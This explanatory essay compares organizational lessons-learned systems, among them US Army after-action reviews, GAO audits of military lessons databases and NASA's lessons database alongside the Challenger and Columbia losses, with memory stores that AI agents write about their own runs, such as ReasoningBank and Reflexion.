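# What organizational lessons-learned systems reveal about self-improving agent memory

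## How organizations and AI agents turn experience into stored lessons

A lessons-learned system is an organization's routine for recording experience, drawing lessons from it and passing them on to people who were not there. Armies hold after-action reviews, hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, and space agencies and companies keep databases of past failures and successes. Since about 2023, researchers have built similar systems for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as navigating websites or editing code. The agent's memory is a set of notes that it writes about its own runs and keeps between sessions, and it reads some of them before later tasks. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so whatever the agent learns on the job is stored in the notes.

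Researchers who study organizations and those who study AI agents both ask when a memory of past work makes later work safer and when it entrenches a mistake. Organizational researchers have studied this for decades, mostly in institutions that change slowly and never face the same situation twice. Agent researchers have had only a few years, but they can run the same task repeatedly, with and without a given note.

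### Six stages

Experience passes through roughly the same stages in both kinds of system, though some systems skip one or two.

1. Record. Somebody, or some program, logs what happened. For an agent this log is the run record: the actions, what the agent observed after each one, and the outcome.
2. Judge. A review board, a manager or another model decides whether the run went well.
3. Infer a lesson. Somebody turns one or more records into a general rule or piece of advice.
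4. Store. The lesson goes into a manual, a training course, a database or an agent's text store. Some systems also merge and rewrite what they hold into fewer, more general items, which is consolidation; Anthropic's "dreaming" is an example.
5. Retrieve. A person or a search function chooses which stored items to put before whoever does the next task.
6. Validate or retire. Somebody tests whether the lesson, once acted on, removes the problem it was meant to fix, and withdraws it if it does not.

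An error at one stage carries through to the later ones. If the judge calls a failed run a success, even a careful writer at the third stage will produce a plausible explanation of why the wrong method works, and a good search function will then deliver that explanation to the tasks it seems to fit. Only the last stage can catch the error, and agent researchers have worked on that stage least. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more effort on accumulating and retrieving it than on governing or removing it. They call validation "the missing gate", by which they mean a check between writing an item and filing it. A system could use both that check and a later test of whether the lesson works, which has to wait until somebody has acted on it.

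### The loop inside an agent

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's version in a few symbols. A finished task leaves a run record τ and some feedback r about how it went. From the pair (τ, r) the system distils a stored item E, and after n items the store is

M = {E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ}.

When a new task x arrives, the system picks out the relevant items, M(x), and joins them to the text of the task. The model then produces its answer:

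y = π_θ([x; M(x)]).

Here π stands for the model's behavior and θ for its weights. Since θ stays fixed, experience can affect the next answer only through M(x). A lesson, good or bad, therefore affects only the tasks for which the search function picks it. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish two ways of running the loop. In the offline version, designers build the store beforehand from a fixed set of runs and then freeze it. In the online version, the store grows while the agent works, so notes from one run influence the next, which produces more notes. This allows a mistake to reinforce itself, which can't happen in the offline version.

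Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept each part of their online system, *ReasoningBank*, simple, which makes it easy to examine. In one example, a user asks a shopping site's agent for the date of their first purchase. ReasoningBank converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and uses it to find the most similar past task. It copies the lessons from that task into the agent's instructions and asks the agent to discuss, at each step, whether to use them. Without memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the latest date. With memory, it followed a stored hint to the full order history and found the correct date.

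After the run, the same underlying model reads the request, the actions and the final state of the page. Without an answer key, it judges whether the run succeeded or failed. It then writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short passage of content. It is instructed to explain why a successful run worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. The system adds the new items to the store without changing existing ones. ReasoningBank therefore has five of the six stages, but it never tests or removes a lesson.

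The method raised the average success rate on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken these, so the improvements are more informative than the absolute success rates.

Some smaller experiments, on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, test memory more directly. The agent's success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added. Success was highest when the agent retrieved lessons from only one past task. It solved 39.0% of tasks with no memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task, and 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four. The drop from one to two is about seven tasks, which could be due to chance, so the steady decline is more persuasive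 than any single drop.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked the judge against the true results and found it right 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges of different quality, success rates barely changed between 70% and 90% accuracy and were highest at 100%. They concluded that the method tolerates a noisy judge. This is only partly reassuring because the simulation flipped labels at random, while a real judge probably errs in a pattern, passing the same kind of bad run each time. Patterned errors accumulate in the memory store instead of partly canceling out as random ones do.

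*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one of two well-known forerunners of ReasoningBank, had an agent retry the same task. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which the agent reads before trying again. The memory usually holds only one to three reflections. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retrying, while the same agent without them stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

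*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond retrying a single task by carrying lessons across tasks. It extracts reusable routines from runs and replaces the particulars with blanks, so "dry cat food" becomes a blank for any product name. It can work offline from prepared examples, or online from runs that a judge model labels successful. On a set of map tasks, it first learned to find a place by its name, and later built on that routine to look up the place's zip code. With GPT-4, it solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written routines. It discards failed runs, which ReasoningBank keeps.

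*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) groups Reflexion and Agent Workflow Memory together because both give stored text to a model that still decides each step. ReasoningBank does the same. A stored lesson is advice, and the agent may misread it, ignore it or follow it where it does not apply, as an employee may with a memo.

### Routines without their history

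*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the research, gives the standard account of how organizations learn from experience. It describes them as turning inferences from their history into routines, a term it uses broadly to include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines outlast the people who made them and pass on "the lessons, but not the history", so a newcomer can follow a rule without knowing what led to it. Organizations are also guided by targets, and they distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either.

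Much of this closely matches how an agent's memory works. ReasoningBank's judge returns only "success" or "failure". The system keeps the original record of each run, but the agent sees only the titles and contents of the lessons. For example, it sees that it should check the full order history, but not which site or mishap the lesson came from. If the site changed, the agent couldn't tell from the lesson that the reason for it no longer applied.

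*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) argues against discarding history. A company may set a policy in March, revise it in June and reverse it in September, and a system that reduces each document to facts limits what it can answer before anyone asks a question. Mem++ stores every document whole, with its date, and leaves the choice between versions to the model that answers. On 73 questions about a fictional organization's decisions, it scored 57.6 with GPT-4.1 mini, against 44.5 for the best rival memory system. Plain search over chunks of the original text scored 55.0, so most of the advantage seems to come from keeping the original text.

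For doing new tasks, as opposed to answering questions about the past, the evidence favors distilled lessons over raw records. On a question-answering test, Shinn and colleagues found that a written reflection added 8 percentage points beyond the gain from the raw record of the last attempt. On WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ouyang and colleagues got 48.8% with lessons and 42.1% with a method that supplies past runs as examples. An agent that has to both act and explain why it acts that way would probably need both lessons and records.

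Organizations do learn from experience, and Levitt and March begin with the cleanest case. In aircraft factories of the 1930s and 1940s, labor costs fell with the number of airframes already built, approximately as

Cₙ = C₁ · n^(−a),

where Cₙ is the labor cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, for instance, each doubling of output cuts the cost of the next airframe by about a fifth. A factory gives fast, clear feedback on one repeated job. Most organizational experience is much less tidy, and two of the ways in which learning goes wrong there matter for agents.

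Superstitious learning happens when people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the outcome. For example, a firm may adopt a new pricing policy just as its market picks up, and its managers credit the policy for the higher profits and keep it. When times are very good or very bad, outcomes give almost no information about which routine is better. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so an organization becomes attached to whatever it tried first. In very bad times every routine fails, so it keeps switching in search of one that works.

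An organization can fall into a competency trap without misjudging cause and effect. Suppose an office has used one software package for years and finishes its monthly report in an hour. A better package would take half an hour after some practice, but three hours on the first day. Each month the staff choose the old package because it is faster for now, and they get a little better at it, so they never get the practice that would make the new one faster. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine as examples. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* makes the same point that growing skill at existing procedures makes experiments with others less attractive. The trap is more likely when an organization chooses quickly between routines, and less likely when it learns new routines quickly.

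Both failures arise because ordinary experience is poor evidence. Important events are rare, success discourages experiments, and several causes usually change at once. Levitt and March recommend patience and fewer, larger changes, because an organization that keeps adjusting never sees enough of any one arrangement to judge it. An agent that adds up to three notes after every task does roughly the opposite. But an agent can repeat the same task, which a factory or an army rarely can. Ouyang and colleagues had their agent attempt the same shopping task five times and compare the attempts before writing any lesson. The success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%.

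### Judging a decision by its result

Psychologists have studied the second stage, judging. Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but it kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), people gave the same decision, with the same odds, an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died.

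That experiment had only 20 participants, all undergraduates, and each of them rated both versions, so some repeated their earlier answer. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran it with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was larger, and it appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Hindsight bias is a mistake about probability, in which people who know an outcome see it as more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 demonstration by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated the odds that others, who did not know, would give that ending. In the surgery experiment everyone knew the 8% figure, so a misjudged probability could not explain the result. In real reviews the two biases can add up, because a death makes the risk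 look obvious and the decision look careless.

Results can still be useful to a reviewer. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that outcomes over a series of similar decisions can correct the reviewer's estimate of the odds. But when the odds are already known, a single outcome does not help in judging a single decision. Memory systems that write lessons after each run work from single outcomes, usually without known odds, so they have some reason to use the result but could easily give it too much weight.

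### When a finding about organizations applies to agents

Two tests help decide whether a finding carries over. Does its cause exist in agents? And have researchers observed the effect in them?

Levitt and March note, for example, that organizations leave much of their experience unrecorded because recording it costs too much. An agent's software can log every step for almost nothing, so this cause is largely absent and the finding gives little reason for worry. The cause of outcome bias is more likely to be present in agents. ReasoningBank tells the model that writes its lessons whether the attempt was judged a success or a failure, and it uses a different prompt for each verdict. Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing an outcome draws people's attention to the arguments that fit it. Language models may have the same weakness, but until someone tests this, outcome bias in agents remains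 a well-motivated guess. An effect may also appear in agents for a different reason than it does in organizations, and then the remedy that worked in a hospital or an army may do nothing, even if the symptom looks the same.

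## The US Army's after-action reviews and lessons-learned center

Soon after an exercise or mission, US Army soldiers hold an after-action review, a structured discussion of what they planned, what happened, why, and what to change. The Army also runs a center that gathers lessons from many units and publishes them for soldiers who were not there. Experiments suggest that the reviews help participants, but auditors of the wider system found units repeating mistakes that earlier units had written down.

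### A battle with its own records

The Army opened the National Training Center in 1981 at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. A resident opposing force of about 1,500 soldiers used Soviet tactics and drove US vehicles modified to look Soviet, according to *Army Training* (1986), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. Each visiting unit spent 14 days in mock battles against this force and in live-fire exercises. In the mock battles, soldiers and vehicles carried a laser system that immediately signaled each kill or near miss.

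To record each battle, the center monitored radio traffic, filmed from a mountaintop and with eight mobile cameras, and used computers to log vehicle positions and laser hits. It also had 126 observers watch and take notes. The unit saw this material in its after-action review and took home videotaped debriefings and maps of its movements.

A unit reviewing its battle therefore faced evidence it had not written and could not revise. A commander who remembered reaching a hill in time might have to explain why the map showed the tanks a mile short of it. ReasoningBank's agent also has a full log of its run, but the same model acts, judges the run, and writes the lesson.

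The Army's instruments had serious gaps, however. They lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, missed some shots and hits, and displayed some working vehicles as destroyed. In 1984 the Army organization responsible for drawing lessons from the battles judged the digital tapes almost worthless for analysis and advised against buying a computer system to process them. Observers still found the displays useful on the day of a battle, because they could pick out its turning points and discuss them with people who had been there. Comparing dozens of units over several years required much more complete data.

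### How the opposing force reviews its own work

Accounts differ on when the after-action review began. *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), from NWCG, the group that coordinates US wildfire agencies, dates it to the mid-1970s and adds that line officers took a decade to accept it fully. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) dates it to 1981. During the Gulf War, small groups of soldiers began holding reviews on their own initiative, in foxholes and around vehicles.

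Darling and two colleagues describe in detail how the opposing force, which by then had 2,500 members, reviewed its own battles. All three were consultants, and one of them, Moore, had commanded the force, so they had reason to present it favorably.

The cycle starts before the battle. The commander writes an order that states the task, its purpose, the commander's intent and the desired result, and each subordinate repeats the mission back in their own words. The leaders then walk through the battle on a scale model of the terrain and state what they expect to do in each phase. This turns the plan into a prediction that can be compared with what happens in the battle. It also gives some protection against hindsight bias, since nobody has to reconstruct the unit's expectations afterward.

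After each significant phase, the unit meets to answer four questions:

- What results did we intend?
- What results did we get?
- What caused them?
- What will we sustain or improve?

A meeting may last only ten minutes, and the force holds dozens a week. Participants set rank aside, and senior leaders admit their own mistakes first. At the end, the senior commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next battle, because a longer list would overwhelm the units.

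In one battle the force had to protect a cave complex full of munitions. The visiting infantry took the route the defenders least expected, the scouts were slow to report it, and much of the defenders' firepower arrived too late or not at all. The first lesson was to find and attack infantry before the soldiers left their trucks. But that lesson did not cover where the scouts should patrol or how the gunners could hit a moving target in the dark. No one knew yet whether finding the infantry sooner would have saved the caves.

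According to Darling and colleagues, the force's leaders knew that most lessons from a first review are incomplete or wrong. They counted a lesson as learned only after soldiers had changed what they did and seen the change work. They also retested methods that had succeeded, for instance by repeating a mission at night.

The opposing force almost always won, although the visiting brigades were larger and better equipped. Its record is only weak evidence that its after-action reviews helped it win, because it fought on the same ground every month against newcomers.

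### What the experiments measure

Better evidence comes from studies that compare people who held reviews with people who did not, or the same people before and after. These studies usually report the effect as

d = (average with reviews − average without) / standard deviation,

so a d of 1 means that reviews raised performance by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

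A 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples from 31 studies estimated the effect of reviews on performance at d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The published summary gives the 0.67 as a 25% improvement, which matches a rise in percentile rank rather than a 25% increase in completed tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the average performer with reviews does about as well as someone at the 75th percentile without them, 25 points above the middle.

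*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of d = 0.79. It included a wider range of outcomes than the earlier estimate did. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists them as task performance, knowledge, attitudes such as confidence, and processes such as teamwork. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that reviews improve performance more than the earlier estimate suggested.

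In both meta-analyses, reviews worked better when their focus matched what people wanted to improve, such as when a team discussed its work as a team. In the 2013 data, team reviews had an effect of 1.20 on team performance but only 0.41 on individual performance. However, much of that difference came from two extreme results, and the team figure drops to 0.55 without them.

The two analyses differ on recordings and facilitators. In the 2013 analysis, reviews with video or similar aids did about as well as those without (0.66 against 0.62). Reviews with a facilitator seemed three times as effective as those without (0.75 against 0.25), but the lower figure rests on only two samples. Keiser and Arthur found that objective recordings help, and that reviews without a facilitator work especially well for teams or when combined with such recordings. QIC-WD adds that recordings matter less when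 an expert leads an individual's review. A recording and an expert may partly substitute for each other, since either can correct a faulty memory.

Keiser and Arthur found that highly structured reviews were more effective than looser ones in the military, but that the two were about equally effective in health care.

All of this evidence comes from people who took part in a review, usually over a short period. The average session in the 2013 analysis lasted about 18 minutes, and people typically attended about three. Only six of the 46 samples came from real work instead of simulations, and the effect in those six was 0.56. Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. The experiments give good reason to hold reviews, but they provide little evidence on whether the benefit lasts for years or reaches soldiers in another unit.

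### Reviewing what went right

Reviews often concentrate on failure. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether soldiers also learn from studying their successes. They studied 98 men in two companies of an elite Israeli army unit during a navigation course. Each soldier memorized a route and then walked it alone without a map, trying to find about five points as quickly as possible. After each exercise, he reviewed it with a commander for about 15 minutes.

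In the second week, commanders asked one company only about its failures, as usual, and asked the other about its successes too. Over three exercises that week, the average score rose from 54.4 to 71.3 in the failures-only company and from 46.4 to 76.4 in the other. The company asked about both improved faster, but the difference was only borderline significant, and Ellis and Davidi found no overall difference in performance between the companies. That company had also started lower, so some of its gain may have been a return to its normal level.

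Interviews with ten soldiers from each company provide clearer evidence of what changed. Ellis and Davidi asked each soldier to explain one success and one failure, and counted the causes he named.

| Average number of causes named for a success | Before the change | After the second week | After the third week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that reviewed successes from the second week | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
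| Company that reviewed successes only in the third week | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

In each company, explanations of success became richer only after commanders began asking about success. The new explanations referred more often to planning, study and experience. A longer list of causes is not necessarily more accurate, since a soldier who succeeded by luck could name nine causes and be wrong about all of them. Ellis and Davidi suggest that a careful review can expose luck, but they did not test this. The army refused to let them include a company that held no reviews or one that discussed only successes, so the experiment cannot show the effect of reviewing successes alone.

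The ReasoningBank experiments instead started with lessons from successes alone, and the agent did somewhat better when it also had lessons from failures. Both results favor keeping both kinds of lesson, though neither result is strong.

### A center for everyone else's lessons

An after-action review directly teaches only the people who attend it. By the mid-1980s the Army had invested heavily in the National Training Center but had no method for recording what units learned there, according to the Army's *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System*. The 1983 invasion of Grenada had shown that it also had no system for collecting lessons from combat. In 1985 it set up the Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to collect lessons from both training and combat. The center's staff first collected combat lessons during the invasion of Panama in December 1989.

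The Army's history defines a lesson learned as "validated knowledge and experience", which is close to the opposing force's standard. But the six steps it lists for the center's work are to plan, collect, analyze, publish, distribute and archive, and none of them involves testing a lesson. Military writers often call an untested item a "lesson observed", to distinguish it from one that has changed what people do and has worked. By that standard, a center could do all six steps well and still produce only lessons observed.

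### What the auditors found

GAO examined the system three times in a decade. In 1986 it reported that the training center gave units realistic practice, but that units in 1985 still had trouble in many of the same areas as in 1981. The Army had recorded these problems but had no system for finding their causes and fixing them.

GAO's *Army Training* (1993) recommended that the Army rank the problems it found and track whether its schools resolved them. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented, citing a remedial action program that formally began in April 1994. Yet GAO's next audit describes the Army as still preparing such a program and expecting to start it in September 1995.

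That audit, GAO's *Military Training* (1995), covered all four services and the Joint Staff, which coordinates them. It found weaknesses at almost every stage between recording a problem and confirming a fix.

| | Collecting lessons | Looking for trends | Testing fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Drew on many sources, including independent observers | Yes | No formal testing, but planned |
| Marine Corps | Received only about half of the required reports | Not routinely | Required |
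| Navy | Left out debriefings held after exercises | No | Not required |
| Air Force | One command collected five lessons in all of 1991 | Not routinely | Required, but in place at two of four commands contacted |
| Joint Staff | Checked reports against the exercise schedule | Not routinely | Left to regional commanders, who seldom did it |

The Air Force reported in 1993 that almost every problem in its Somalia operation was already in the joint lessons database from earlier exercises and operations. It concluded, "We end up paying again to achieve the same undesirable results." Joint Staff officials told GAO that poor training on the system for planning air and sea transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

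Few people looked at the stored lessons. One Air Force command held over 4,000 of them and in 1994 received about one request a week from its units, which had to ask by mail. Some units did not know that the database existed. The Navy distributed its database on compact disc, but it also held over 4,000 reports, which were not ranked by importance. Busy officers had no training in searching it, and some relied on newsletters, messages and conversations with colleagues on other ships. People may therefore still have been learning when they rarely used the database, but informal contacts are easily lost when people move to new posts.

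The Navy also left out any lesson similar to one already in its database. This kept the database tidier but removed evidence that a problem recurred, so nobody could use it to tell a mishap that happened once from one that happened every year. An agent's memory that merges similar notes has the same weakness unless it records how many it merged.

Testing was the weakest stage. Joint Staff rules allowed senior officials to close a problem by declaring that the fix had worked. GAO found that regional commanders seldom tested fixes in later exercises, because nobody required them to and they had too little time to study old problems before planning new exercises. The Defense Department replied that testing is not always the right way to confirm a fix. GAO accepted this, but still considered the lack of testing a major reason problems recurred.

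GAO's evidence is also limited because the auditors mostly listed the types of problems that kept appearing, without measuring how often each occurred. If units made a mistake half as often as before, it would still appear on the list every year.

The Army analyzed friendly-fire incidents at the National Training Center from 1990 to 1993, then wrote and carried out a plan to correct the causes. Incidents there fell by more than 50%. GAO measures the fall from 1990 in one passage and from the start of the plan in another, so it is hard to say how much of it came after the plan. Other changes in those years may also have helped. Even so, the Army tracked the number of incidents over time, acted on the causes and counted again, which the other services' databases gave them no routine way to do.

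### What has changed since 1995

On paper, the military has adopted much of GAO's advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now divide the joint lessons program into discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. In 2026 the Army put its lessons-learned and force-development organizations under one new directorate, whose duties include checking whether changes achieve the intended results, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate*. The Army planned to have the directorate fully running by about July 8, 2026, so it has little track record yet.

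Later audits suggest the older problems persist in some places. In 2015, GAO's *Operational Contract Support* called for better collection of lessons about using contractors in military operations and improvements to the joint database. HSToday reported that GAO also found the Marine Corps kept its lessons about operating the F-35 fighter on its own website and shared them with other services through personal contacts, such as phone calls to colleagues.

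The most recent public assessment covers the training of Ukrainian forces after Russia's 2022 invasion. In the public version of a November 2024 report, GAO warned that the Defense Department's lessons from this training may not be comprehensive or timely. The DoD Office of Inspector General also examined how the department collects and uses lessons from the war, but its *Evaluation of DoD Efforts to Collect, and Integrate Observations* (2025) is classified, with no redacted version. The public audits each cover a single activity, so they can't show whether units across the services repeat mistakes less often than they did in 1995.

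### When every lesson adds a check

Shell Oil began trying the after-action review in 1998 at the suggestion of a board member, a retired general, and other companies followed. Darling and colleagues studied reviews and similar processes at more than a dozen companies, nonprofits and government agencies, and found that few learned from them in a meaningful way. At one manufacturer, a team spent hours reviewing a project's third failure before a leader who had read the earlier reports realized that the team was rediscovering the same mistakes.

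A telecom company had the opposite trouble. Its project managers reviewed every project rigorously and turned each problem into a technical fix for future projects. After several months they had added so many steps and checks that the process was causing delays. Each check may have been sensible, but the team didn't try the fixes on its current projects, where it might have noticed the delays sooner. Darling and colleagues give no figures for the delays, and a single case can't show how common the problem is.

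Safety researchers call a similar buildup "safety clutter". A 2018 paper, quoted by the Australian university RMIT, defines it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but do not make operational work safer. Clutter grows when people duplicate an existing check, extend a rule to work where the danger is absent, or specify a task in more detail than it needs. It takes time away from useful precautions and can lead workers to comply only superficially.

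Safety clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, from the safety-software firm myosh, quotes researchers who found that none of the organizations they studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Managers who add a check after an accident are visibly doing something, but they take the blame if they remove one and anything then goes wrong, even if the check never prevented an accident.

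ReasoningBank never removes a lesson either, but a lesson has little effect on the agent unless the search function selects it. A safety rule, by contrast, usually applies to everyone on the site. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes construction firms that responded to serious incidents with blanket requirements, which then burdened work where the original risk did not exist. Some practices continued out of habit long after conditions had changed. One safety coordinator said of a generic, outdated policy still in place, "it does not match what we actually do now."

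## NASA's lessons database and the two shuttle losses

NASA kept much of its experience in a searchable database of lessons from across the agency and in the space shuttle's flight record. It told managers to consult the database, but many ignored it. Engineers and managers reviewed the flight record before every launch. Twice they concluded from that record that a known fault was safe to fly with, and each time all seven crew members died.

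### A database with few readers

The Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and went online in 1994, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Staff at NASA's centers screened each new lesson before headquarters gave it a final review. The lesson then stayed in the database indefinitely, and nobody checked whether it was still relevant.

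GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit that followed the loss of two Mars spacecraft in 1999, includes a survey of all 192 NASA program and project managers. Of the 115 who replied, 23% had submitted a lesson to NASA's lessons database in the previous two years, 43% had not, and another 27% had never heard of the database.

Managers who knew of the database had trouble finding what they needed among more than 900 lessons on topics ranging from management to hardware. One official said going through them took about two weeks. In the survey, 58% of managers said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time.

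A better search function would have solved only part of the problem. Managers also had little time to write lessons, and some feared that admitting a mistake would hurt their careers. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up," one wrote. Like the Navy officers who skipped their service's database, NASA's managers relied on project reviews, briefings and talks with colleagues, so they knew much more about lessons from their own center than from others.

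GAO cites the Mars Polar Lander as a case where NASA failed to apply a lesson. NASA had learned from the earlier loss of the Mars Observer that a spacecraft should keep sending data to Earth during critical moments. The Lander was built without the equipment to do this during its descent, and the $113 million craft disappeared while landing in December 1999. Investigators concluded that false signals from its unfolding legs had probably shut down the engines too early. Data from the descent would have helped them explain the loss but probably wouldn't have prevented it. The designers may also have known the lesson and left the equipment out to save money, in which case a better database would have made no difference.

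Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen of them (57%) had used the database, 12 (43%) had contributed to it, and only six found it useful. The 43% isn't directly comparable with GAO's 23%, because GAO asked about the previous two years, while the inspector general asked about a whole project.

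Managers called the database outdated and hard to use, and some thought their missions were too unusual for anyone else's lessons to apply. One found nothing useful there, but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box." Team members also moved to other projects soon after launch. NASA's earlier rules had required managers to record lessons at major milestones, but from 2007 they had to do so only when the project closed. By then, many of the people who remembered the project's early decisions had left.

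More money did not reliably produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide work, and contributed five. These were the only two centers that fully followed NASA's procedure for lessons, so following it did not guarantee many lessons. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had its own internal process covering all its projects, which may explain its steady contributions.

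The inspector general doubted that the database was worth its cost of about $780,000 a year. NASA's chief engineer called it a worthwhile investment and promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer. The two audits show that few managers relied on the database. Neither compared the failure rates of projects that used it with those of projects that did not, so they don't show how much harm the low use did.

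### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers intended the secondary ring to seal the joint if the primary ring failed, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. But they had lengthened part of the joint to fit the second ring, and the longer joint bent more easily under pressure than the older design it was based on.

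Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching anyway, and called her answer the normalization of deviance: people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. The original design predicted no such damage, so any erosion of an O-ring by hot gas violated the specification.
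2. After the first case, engineers analyzed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. NASA made a temporary fix or accepted the risk, and flew again.
3. The analysis now allowed for some erosion. When more erosion appeared, engineers took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted.
4. Each worse case that a shuttle survived became part of the "experience base" against which engineers judged the next one, so the limit of acceptable damage kept moving.
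5. NASA lowered the problem's official status. It moved the joint from the category of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle to a category for parts with a backup. In the month before *Challenger*'s launch, it closed the problem in its reporting system.

This drift was hard to notice because every mission had many technical problems, engineers examined each case of erosion separately, and several clean flights usually followed a damaged one.

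A launch in January 1985, after three unusually cold nights, could have stopped the process. Hot gas eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one, blackening the putty between them. Engineers first saw this as a strong warning, but played it down after analysis because the erosion was within the range they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return. They realized they needed data on how O-rings behaved in the cold, but NASA gave collecting it low priority because it had already classed the problem as minor.

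The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was colder still. In a conference call with NASA the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay. They proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but had little data to support it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, answered with the reasons Thiokol had given for approving earlier flights. "When do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

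On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, although normally they had to show that it was safe. They could not, partly because NASA had treated the O-ring damage on earlier flights as minor and never collected the evidence that might have shown otherwise.

### The same reasoning about foam

*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the history of foam loss flight by flight. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter does not independently confirm her theory. The flight records are better evidence because anyone can check them.

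NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. Yet after the first shuttle flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protected *Columbia* from heat. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near the tank's front attachment to the shuttle.

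| Launch | Foam lost from the left bipod ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the problem without correcting the cause |
| January 1990 | Part of a larger area of damage | Made vent holes in nearby foam, on the theory that trapped gas had pushed it off |
| June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue |
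| October 1992 and March 1994 | Two smaller pieces | Did not notice until the Board requested a review of old images |
| October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which hit a booster | Asked for an analysis, but flew two more missions before it was due |

NASA had formally classified the earlier bipod foam losses it noticed as problems that had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Managers did not classify the October 2002 loss this way, although their own photo analysts had recommended it.

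Before the next flight, the manager of the fuel tank project presented slides with reasons to launch. He said that foam had never caused damage that threatened safety in 112 flights, and that the chance of losing foam had not changed. The Board pointed out that this meant another loss was just as likely as before. The manager also wrongly said that the ramp's design had not changed.

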